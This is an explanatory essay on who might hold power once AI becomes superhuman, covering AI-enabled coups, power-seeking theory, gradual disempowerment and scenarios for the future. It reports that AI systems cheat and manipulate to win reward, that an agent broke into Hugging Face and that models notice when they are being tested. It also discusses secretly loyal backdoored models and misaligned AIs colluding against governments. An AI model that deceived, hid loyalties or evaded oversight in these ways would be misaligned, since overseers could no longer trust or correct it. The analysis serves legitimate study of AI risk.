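In mathematics, very few people have access to the best AI. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. OpenAI used an unreleased model for both Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts, and it was still unavailable to the public in late November, more than eleven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI also restricts access to its cyber model. The companies therefore decide which problems their best systems work on, when to announce the results, and how much of the evidence outsiders see. Alpöge suggested that he waited for Anthropic's stock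 market launch, reportedly the biggest ever, before publishing his proof.

The cost of computing keeps some competitors out. AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing to attack these famous problems, according to BBC estimates cited in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, and few mathematics departments could pay that much for one attempt. But at three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, most of the October work was probably far cheaper. Many universities could afford similar work if OpenAI released the model, so the main barrier for ordinary research problems is permission rather than cost.

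Companies give the public some powerful tools. Meta says that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Such access increases many people's "power to", but it also makes them depend on a company that can change the terms or end the offer. A company can't take back an open-weight model in the same way once people have downloaded it.

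No single company has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. The race in mathematics has been just as close. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result ten weeks after OpenAI's. That same month, the two companies announced solutions within a day of each other to a problem Leslie Valiant posed in 1979 about which calculations computers can do efficiently.

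Frequent changes in the lead are good evidence against a lasting monopoly, but not against control by a small group. The lead could change hands every seven weeks between the same two or three companies, and everyone else would still depend on them. Counting the changes also doesn't show how large each lead was. A company that is slightly ahead for seven weeks gains much less than one that is far ahead for the same time.

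Epoch AI also found that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. At the recent growth rate of METR's 80% time horizon, a model four months behind can handle tasks only about half as long as those the best model can handle. The gap is wider if unreleased models are included. If a company used its best model privately for three months before anyone outside could test it, an apparent lag of four months would be a lag of seven. People also need hardware to run an open-weight model, so publishing one doesn't give a small university the same capacity as a large AI company.

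None of these systems is superhuman AI, so we can't tell from their record how much power superhuman AI would bring. Control of models, money and computers also isn't the same as political power. AI companies still operate under laws they don't make, and their influence over other people depends partly on institutions they don't run. OpenAI could publish 722 manuscripts in a day, but it couldn't make mathematicians accept them. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a published solution has survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance, and in early December it still hadn't decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI could qualify. A lead in AI might let a company or government override such institutions, depending on what it could do with that lead and how others responded.

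## Analyses of who would hold the power

Work on who would control superhuman AI is mostly argument. Researchers ask who could gain power, how, and what obstacles they would face. The main possibilities they consider are that power would go to a state or company that pulls far ahead, to a few people leading such a state or company, to the AI systems themselves, or to no one in particular.

### One state or one developer

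Power is very unequal today, but no one comes close to dominating everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Even a company that earned 1% and doubled its income every year, while everyone else's grew by 3%, would take about seven years to match the rest of the world combined. Governments would have time to tax it, regulate it or take it over. The case for a decisive strategic advantage therefore usually relies on an intelligence explosion, a process faster than commercial growth in which the leading developer's AI speeds up its own research.

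If AI makes research twelve times as fast for a developer three months ahead of its closest rival, the developer makes three years of progress, measured at today's pace, before the rival reaches the point where the speedup began. The table also converts the lead into METR's 80% time horizon, assuming the horizon keeps doubling with every 4.2 months of progress at today's pace.

| Speed of research | What a three-month lead is worth at today's pace | Length of task the leader's AI can handle, compared with the rival's |
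|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Twice today's | 6 months | 2.7 times |
| Twelve times today's | 3 years | About 380 times |

The rival is still only three months behind in calendar time. If its own research speeds up in the same way, in three months it will have everything the leader has now. So the leader has about three months to turn its advantage into something the rival can't undo. That may be long enough to attack computer networks, but it is very little time to build factories.

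Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why a large gap in AI capability would be dangerous. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to patch the software flaws that AI finds, detect AI-run fraud and stop AI-guided drones. She expects every country's armed forces to eventually depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so a defender can get an AI about as good as the attacker's. After an intelligence explosion, a gap of a few months could leave everyone but the leader with defences that no longer work.

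The hardest obstacle for a state is another state's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways AI might neutralise them. It could locate the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or it could design an impenetrable missile defence. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

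Fearon has a strong point, because a first strike has to be almost perfect. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. The attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. But these figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker who broke into the network that carries launch orders might disable every launcher at once, and hacking is one of the things AI does best. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid confidence that the AI would fail, and equally to avoid confidence that it would succeed.

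Theft and imitation would reduce the lead. A trained model is a large file, and spies who copied the leader's file once a month would keep their own country within a month of the leader. At twelvefold speed, the lead would then never exceed a year of today's progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the leading companies' security is good enough to prevent this. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, might well leak if a company delayed their release for safety reasons. A thief would still need the hardware to run the stolen model. Imitation without theft is slower. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best ones, which at twelvefold speed would equal four years of today's progress.

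Deterrence also does not stop a leader that outgrows everyone else without attacking. A study in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that works on explosive AI progress, examines whether a first mover could secure such growth by shutting its rivals out of space. Taking the best orbits and sites on the Moon would raise a rival's costs by only 5–7%. The first mover could instead use interceptors in orbit to shoot down rockets as they took off. These would cost roughly $150–390 billion, which the United States could afford, but rivals could launch many rockets at once, destroy the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. The study estimates about an 85% chance that growth in space produces a big lead that others could still make up, and about a 5% chance that it produces a decisive strategic advantage.

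A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind in AI may start a war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could therefore cause a catastrophe even if such an advantage is impossible to obtain.

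A state is more likely than a company to hold this power, because it already has an army and legal authority, and it can seize a company on its territory. A company would have to hide its lead from its own government or win that government's support.

### A few people at the top

Dean, the head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wrote the essay that launched the team's blog in September 2026, speaking only for himself. He starts from the fact that no ruler has ever been able to rule alone. Rulers need soldiers and police officers to use force for them, officials to carry out their decisions, and taxpayers to fund it all. Each group can refuse, so rulers have had to bargain with them. If machines can fight, administer and produce most of what the state taxes, the ruler no longer needs to bargain. Dean adds that people could lose their influence while elections carried on as usual.

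Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge by giving countries with educated and free populations an advantage, and that AI may take that advantage away. The link between industry and democracy is loose, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial powers. Oil states may be a closer comparison. Many governments that live on oil revenue are barely accountable to their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Norway's example suggests that a government that no longer needs its people's taxes doesn't automatically turn against them, especially if strong institutions are already in place.

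Refusal protects people partly because many individuals have to go along with an illegal order. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only 12% of the time. Twenty copies of one AI would probably all make the same decision, so if that AI has a 90% chance of obeying, all 20 would obey about 90% of the time. Human officers don't decide independently, because many of them wait to see which side is winning. But a plotter still has to persuade many people without any of them raising the alarm, which is much harder than changing the instructions of one system.

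*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could exploit this. In the most open, a leader replaces human staff with AIs loyal to the leader personally. For example, a president might buy an automated army that obeys the commander-in-chief whether or not an order is legal. The purchase could look like ordinary modernisation, and the danger would lie in the part of the specification that determines whom the machines obey when the president and the courts disagree.

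Secret loyalties are harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it gets a chance to help that person seize power. Governments and other companies might then buy the model and install it in armies, ministries and power stations. If the company uses its AI to build the next generation, the model can also pass the loyalty on to its successors. Ordinary tests may not reveal the loyalty, because they don't give the model a real chance to help that person seize power.

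If a few people in a company or government have exclusive access to the best AI system, they can ask it for plans, cyberweapons, propaganda or new military technology that nobody else can match, without having to tamper with the system. They might have the equivalent of millions of loyal experts while their opponents still relied on human advisers. This is the most direct way a lead in AI could enable a coup, since a lead of a few months gives insiders that long to act before anyone outside has a comparable system.

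A takeover may also be hard to recognize. Davidson discusses the paper in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview that also covers executive coups, in which elected leaders expand the powers of the office they already hold. It can be unclear when such a leader has seized power, so the people who might resist may never agree that it is time to act.

Military automation makes personal loyalty and secret loyalty especially dangerous. An essay by Forethought describes aircraft already in development that let one pilot direct several drones. The drones replace human wingmen, who could have questioned an order. Another AI could direct the drones, and yet another could direct that one, until a single person commanded the whole force. Generals may want this because machines don't panic, tire or take years to train. Officers whose careers are at risk will resist, but the essay predicts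 that this will mainly delay automation. For example, the US Air Force was slow to adopt drones until wartime demand forced it to.

The essay examines how countries control nuclear weapons to find safeguards for military AI. A launch order passes down the chain of command unchanged, so the crew can check a code to confirm that it came from the top. But an AI commander ordered to "take and hold this island" has to work out new orders for each ship and issue them on its own authority. Anyone who captures that commander, or makes it secretly loyal to them, therefore controls everything below it. The essay proposes that no single system should command every service or region, that different suppliers should provide the AI, and that the most serious orders should need several independent approvals. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo only if three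 officers agreed, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought published on 26 November 2026, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve the alignment problem. Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of that 23%. The likeliest routes are that an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or that a democratically elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

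These figures rest almost entirely on one person's judgement. The writer describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate. When a route has several steps, small changes in the estimates also greatly affect the result. If a takeover requires five steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is 17%. At 60% for each it would be 8%, and at 80% it would be 33%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a step such as "the army doesn't intervene" has a 60%, 70% or 80% chance. The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Someone who gave that combination an even chance would get about 12% from these routes.

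The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. The ranking depends on a comparison people can examine now, between a company that has to get past a government and a government that has to get past voters, courts and its own staff. It also suggests that handing AI to the state to keep it out of private hands could make matters worse.

### The AI systems themselves

People who use AI to seize power may not keep it. A commenter on *AI enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily have humans control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have removed the last obstacles in its way. But an AI would need a reason to want power, and Ngo's point about motivation left open whether it would have one.

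The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to cure malaria would both do better with more money and computers, and neither would succeed if somebody switched it off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests whether this holds for power in general. He represents an agent's situation as a tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. A function $u$ gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the agent always chooses the strategy with the highest expected value. To represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws $u$ at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any set of values. A goal is convergent if most agents generated this way have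 reason to pursue it.

If $t$ is the part of the tree that the agent reaches and $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of prospects still open to it there, the value of reaching $t$ is

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

If one choice keeps open every option that another does, and more, an agent does no worse by taking it, whatever the agent wants. Most agents also have reason to prefer more options when the two choices lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and shutting down leads to one of them while staying on lets the agent choose among the other nine. If an agent is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it would rather stay on. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal.

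He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose one option guarantees outcome A, and the other tosses a fair coin between B and C. If agents typically love one outcome and are indifferent to the others, two in three prefer the coin, because their favourite is more likely to be B or C. If they typically dread one outcome and don't mind the others, two in three prefer the guarantee. Neither option gives more power in a sense that holds for both kinds of agent, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants. Many real decisions, such as whether to take a risky but well-paid job, are more like this than like the choice between shutting down and staying on.

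Near-absolute power removes most of this ambiguity. An agent that could bring about any outcome would get its favourite, and nothing else could serve its goals better. Suppose a bid for total control succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to the worst possible outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the bid is worth $p$, so the agent should make it whenever its current prospects are worth less than $p$. If those prospects are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, about 90% of random agents would make a bid with a 90% chance of success, but only 10% would make one with a 10% chance. Tarsney's result is therefore most informative about very strong systems, which are also the hardest to stop, and least informative about weak ones.

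It doesn't follow that real AI systems will seek power. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the purpose of alignment is to produce an unusual agent that doesn't seek control even when it could have it. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, because it isn't clear that aligning agents will be hard. He also calls it a substantive assumption that an agent always maximises expected value. Other philosophers, including Thorstad, deny that earlier formal results gave much support to fears of catastrophe.

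Evidence about the goals of existing systems is more worrying, though interpretations of it differ widely. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that the main danger is the harm governments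 and criminals could do with such tools.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. An agent can break into a company because it was trained to score well, without consciousness or a wish for freedom, as Rendall and colleagues also point out. But the two things Christiano says are missing matter a lot. An agent seeking control has to keep working towards it for months against people who are trying to stop it, while one seeking a high score on a single test stops once it has the score.

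Rival AIs might not keep one another in check either. Cotra suggests that if the systems that ran the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. They would have to trust each other to share the gains, and people in that position often fail to do so. But developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one could easily appear in the others.

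### No one in particular

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of the future without a coup or a rebellious AI. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people choose among products, parties and ideas, but also because these systems need human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI can take over those roles at lower cost, the systems no longer depend on people and may gradually stop doing what people want.

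Each step in handing decisions to AI could look reasonable to the firm that takes it. A firm lets AI make its purchasing decisions because human managers are slower, and then lets it make investment decisions for the same reason. Suppose two groups of firms each start with half the market. Those that let AI decide grow 10% a year, and those that wait for human approval grow 5%. After 30 years the first group is about four times as large as the second and has 80% of the market. Nobody decided that AI should run most of the economy, and a manager who saw the danger and insisted on human approval would only have put their firm in the group that was losing market share.

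Kulveit and colleagues think changes in one area would make changes in other areas harder to correct. Companies with few human workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. AI-written news and AI companions could shape what people regarded as normal. People might still hold elections and own shares, but have little effect on what happened.

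The most serious objection is that this story needs AIs that obey their owners in small matters but fail them in large ones. If alignment works, each firm's AI serves its shareholders, who could ask it how to keep control of the world if they were about to lose it. They could also use AI to understand complicated policies, monitor officials and negotiate agreements. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that good advice doesn't solve a problem of cooperation. Every fishing captain may know that the fish are running out and still lose by stopping alone. But governments have solved many such problems by binding everyone to the same rule, and they could require every firm to get human approval for certain decisions. International competition is harder to deal with because no government can bind its rivals.

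It is also doubtful that people lose their influence when others stop needing their work. Pensioners produce little, yet they have great political power in many democracies because they vote and own property. But they rely on working people and officials to uphold the law, and AI could replace both groups. Every society so far has needed some people's labour, so pensioners are at best weak evidence that people could keep their influence if nobody's labour were needed.

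Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper on coups, tells the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that slower changes could also leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions, even if nobody set out to seize power. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns most people's loss of influence, and it leaves open whether that influence passes to a few owners, to AIs or to a system that no one steers. It is also the hardest of the four answers to test early, because the first signs, such as more automation, higher profits and more reliance on AI advice, would look much the same if everything were going well.

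### When power would spread instead

Whether superhuman AI concentrates power depends on several conditions that people can influence, including the number of developers with comparable systems. If there are two equal developers, either one gains the upper hand as soon as it gets slightly ahead, whereas one of ten would have to become more than nine times as powerful as each of the others to outweigh the rest combined. Such parity would be hard to maintain if research sped up sharply. The developers also have to remain independent, because ten companies that rent the same computers and answer to the same government provide much less protection than ten independent ones.

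Open-weight models would spread power beyond the developers, but they would also help people who want to do harm. If a billion people could use a model that makes mass murder easy, and only one in a million wanted to commit it, there would still be a thousand potential attackers. Dean therefore argues for a balance of power rather than maximum decentralisation. He wants individuals to have broad access to AI, with narrow collective rules for a few serious risks. Open-weight models spread power most safely when defences against their misuse improve at least as fast as the models do.

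Ownership matters because AI could shift income from workers to the owners of machines. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that capital is distributed far more unequally than labour. Suppose the richest 1% of a country own 40% of the capital and earn 10% of the wages. If wages make up 60% of all income, this group receives 22% of the total. If automation reduces the share of wages to 10%, the group receives 37%, even though its share of the capital hasn't changed. A public fund that held shares for every citizen would prevent much of that shift. But shares without votes would give citizens income and no control, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could take the shares away.

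Much therefore depends on checks on government itself. Dario Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he favours some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a truly democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. Joint oversight would also be slow, and autocracies would stay outside it. Checks within a country may be easier to arrange. One of Hadshar's proposals is to give several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a court or parliament could scrutinise a president's plans with tools as good as the president's.

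Most of these measures have to come early. While a parliament still has human police officers to enforce its laws, it can require police robots to refuse illegal orders. If it waits until the robots are on the streets and answer only to the president, it will need the president's consent.

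## Scenarios of good and bad futures

Even if we knew who would hold the power, we would still need to ask what they would do with it. Descriptions of a world with superhuman AI range from the elimination of most disease to human extinction, though many make similar assumptions about what the AI could do.

### Why intelligence doesn't fix goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake), so a system need not become kinder or wiser as it becomes more capable.

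The usual argument separates what an agent believes from what it wants. An agent that plans chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is its estimate of the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. With greater intelligence, the agent makes better estimates and thinks of better actions, but neither improvement changes $u$. For example, a program that designs safe drugs needs an accurate model of how molecules affect the body. If someone reverses the sign of $u$, the program searches for the most harmful molecules instead, and it doesn't need to learn any more biology to do so.

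A few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A very simple system can't pursue a goal it can't represent, and an agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts just as there are physical facts. A superintelligence would presumably discover these facts and might then act on them. This hope has some support if people came to reject slavery partly by reasoning about it. But the objection also assumes that whoever knows what is right will want to do it, and many people lie even though they know lying is wrong. An AI could predict exactly what the wisest philosophers would say and use this only to win their trust. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, so building a superintelligence and relying on it to become good would be a gamble.

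One can also accept the thesis but doubt that it matters much, because a particular combination of intelligence and goals can be possible but very unlikely. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) points out that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the writing they learn from, and that later training seems mainly to select among these. Their goals and abilities therefore come partly from the same source, which makes a bizarre goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, less likely. This is only partly reassuring, because human writing is also full of cruelty and ambition. The thesis rules out inferring that a system is good because it is very intelligent, but it doesn't support inferring that the system is bad either.

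### Four questions that sort the scenarios

Most of the scenarios differ in whether the AI does what its controllers intend, how many people have a say in what it does, how good those people's chosen aims are, and whether people can reverse their mistakes.

| Future | Does the AI do what its controllers intend? | How many people have a say? | How good are the aims? | Can people reverse mistakes? |
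|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared prosperity | Yes | Many | Good | Yes |
| Safe but far below what was possible | Yes | Few or many | Mixed | Less and less |
| Benevolent rule by AI | It has no human controllers | None | Good | Only if the AI allows it |
| Mass-casualty attack | Yes, including for the attacker | Many | Mostly good, but a few people want to kill | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | Yes | One or a few | Bad | No |
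| Loss of control | No | None | Whatever the AI wants | No |

The answer to the fourth question affects how much the other three matter. If a country can't remove a bad government or switch off a faulty system, its first choice of aims has to be good enough, because it won't get another chance to choose better ones.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) classifies experts instead of futures. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect similar AI at about the same time, but think its makers will lose control of it. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the first question. A third group holds the "replacement doctrine" and expects AI to take over many human tasks without letting anyone conquer the world or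 causing human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to this one.

### Decades of medical progress in a few years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

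Amodei imagines this AI as a biologist who designs experiments and tells people or robots how to carry them out, rather than as a tool for analysing data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few people often make several, usually without massive funding. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AIs could work on hundreds at once. He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

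He expects clinical trials to cause less delay than they do now, because drugs with large effects need much smaller trials. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which worked very well.

The evidence that talent is the limit is weaker than it looks. People remember CRISPR because it worked, but not the neglected ideas that would have failed. People who make one great discovery also attract money and good colleagues, which help them make the next.

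Amodei says that his list of likely cures doesn't rest on any rigorous method, and his estimate for cancer shows this weakness. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that AI could reduce deaths and new cases by 95% or more. At 2% a year, 50 to 100 years of progress would reduce the death rate by 64% to 87%. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than speed up the existing trend tenfold. Even a 64% reduction would save millions of lives a year.

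### Futures that are good but not good enough

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that technology has solved all such problems and asks what would be left for people to do. People would lose paid work, and they would also lose much of the reason to exercise if a pill made them just as fit. They might even lose much of the reason to bring up children if a machine did it better. Bostrom thinks life could still contain pleasure, beauty and purposes that people set themselves, as they do in games. Whether that would be enough depends partly on which aims are worth having.

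Someone would also have to decide which aims a powerful AI should serve. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes then agreed. This avoids permanently imposing the opinions of one generation or one company, but nobody knows how to work it out. People also discover what they want partly by finding out what is possible. And if they most want to run their own affairs, an AI that took control to fulfil their wishes would prevent them from doing so.

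The philosopher William MacAskill argues that a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what it could have. A rich and peaceful world might, for example, mistreat enormous numbers of conscious digital minds without realising it. How much value is lost depends on how separate flaws combine. Suppose a civilisation faces five important moral questions and gets 60% of the way to the best answer on each. It achieves 60% of what was possible if the value of its future is the average of the five scores, but only about 8% if the scores multiply because one serious failure spoils successes elsewhere.

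If MacAskill is right, preventing catastrophe isn't the only priority. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of its potential if it did. The expected value of the future is then 8% of that potential. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while guaranteeing that humanity reaches its full potential if it survives would raise it to 80%. This comparison assumes that the value of different futures can be measured on a single numerical scale, which many philosophers doubt.

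In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment. Besides AI takeover, their list of challenges includes:

- new weapons and other highly destructive technologies
- concentration of power and lock-in of values
- the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to people's ability to find out what is true
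- the use of great abundance
- problems that nobody has thought of yet

The speed of change is a particular concern in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". If all the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Aligned AI could give leaders better advice, but they would have to make some decisions before such AI existed, and other decisions would set precedents that are hard to undo.

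### Rule by a benevolent AI

A superintelligence that governed well could prevent wars, cure diseases and share wealth fairly. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that it would still deprive people of an important kind of freedom. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, even a perfectly kind ruler dominates its subjects unless they have effective ways to challenge its decisions.

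Robert Dahl objected to rule by experts partly because no group of people has enough knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have both, so an argument against its rule can't depend on incompetence. Rost turns to David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. For example, a doctor may know what a patient should do, but the patient still decides.

Rost applies six tests to a superintelligence with limited authority. He asks whether its power is legitimate, whether it answers for its actions, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its decisions, whether it handles only what lower levels of government can't, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two, by limiting the AI's remit and making the system more resilient. The other two are harder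 to fix, because citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons and could never match its abilities when they disagreed with it. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because a parliament that doesn't understand the AI's decisions can't hold it to account, notice when it exceeds its remit or judge when to switch it off.

Rost admits that existing institutions don't fully pass all six tests either. Most voters can't follow a central bank's reasoning, but a legislature can look at inflation and unemployment and change the bank's mandate. People could judge an AI by its results too, at least where the results were easy to see. A parent whose child is dying of a curable disease might also gladly give up some self-government for a cure. The exchange is much riskier if it can't be undone, because people would have to be right about the AI's good intentions the first time.

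### Loss of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their argument has four main steps.

1. Developers train an AI to behave usefully, but they can't choose or inspect what it comes to want.
2. It acquires goals that fit its training but lead somewhere else once it has more options. In the same way, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to nourishing food, and people now make sweeteners with no nourishment at all.
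3. It behaves well until it is strong enough to stop anyone interfering.
4. It then uses the world's energy and materials for its own purposes, and people die because it has no reason to leave them what they need.

Amodei thinks arguments like this treat a vague theory about incentives as if it were proof. They usually assume that an AI pursues a goal single-mindedly, whereas the models he has worked with are much less consistent. He still worries about a weaker version of the argument. Models behave in many strange ways, and some of this behaviour could be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

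He describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad person. When the instructions invited it to cheat, the other destructive behaviour stopped. The result supports both sides, since nobody had predicted the problem but the remedy was simple. Someone has to notice a problem to fix it, though, and tests may miss problems if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. The weaker argument assumes less than Yudkowsky and Soares do, and it supports only the conclusion that loss of control is a real risk rather than a near certainty.

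### Mass killing by a few people

An obedient AI could also contribute to a catastrophe. Very few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and those who do tend to have stable careers and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI will guide untrained people who lack these restraints through the months of difficult work required.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the skill to carry out a biological attack, one in a million has the motive, and the two are unrelated. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of people with both is 0.8. If AI gives the skill to one person in ten, that number rises to 800. An attacker would still have to get past the AI's safeguards, obtain materials and avoid the police, and each step gives others a chance to intervene. Some of these barriers are weak. US federal law doesn't require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders, and Amodei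 cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

He thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to, because it takes patience, could infect the attacker, and is hard to aim at particular victims. He replies that terrorists have spent years preparing attacks, and that the motive needs to arise only once.

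How much AI helps is still uncertain. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The randomised trial of laboratory novices used models from the same period and did not confirm a benefit or rule out a doubling, though it measured something different from what Anthropic did.

### Permanent dictatorship

Amodei describes four tools that a dictator could combine. AI surveillance finds opponents, even those who have never openly criticised the government. Years of AI propaganda, closely tailored to each citizen, make new opponents rarer. Autonomous drones suppress the remaining opponents without relying on soldiers, who might refuse to fire. An AI strategist coordinates all this and advises the ruler on dealing with other countries.

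Dictatorships have always ended eventually, through revolts, coups, wars or quarrels over the succession. But a regime can be practically permanent even if it has a small chance of falling each year. If that chance is 2%, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduces it to 0.02%, the regime has a 98% chance of lasting a century and lasts 5,000 years on average.

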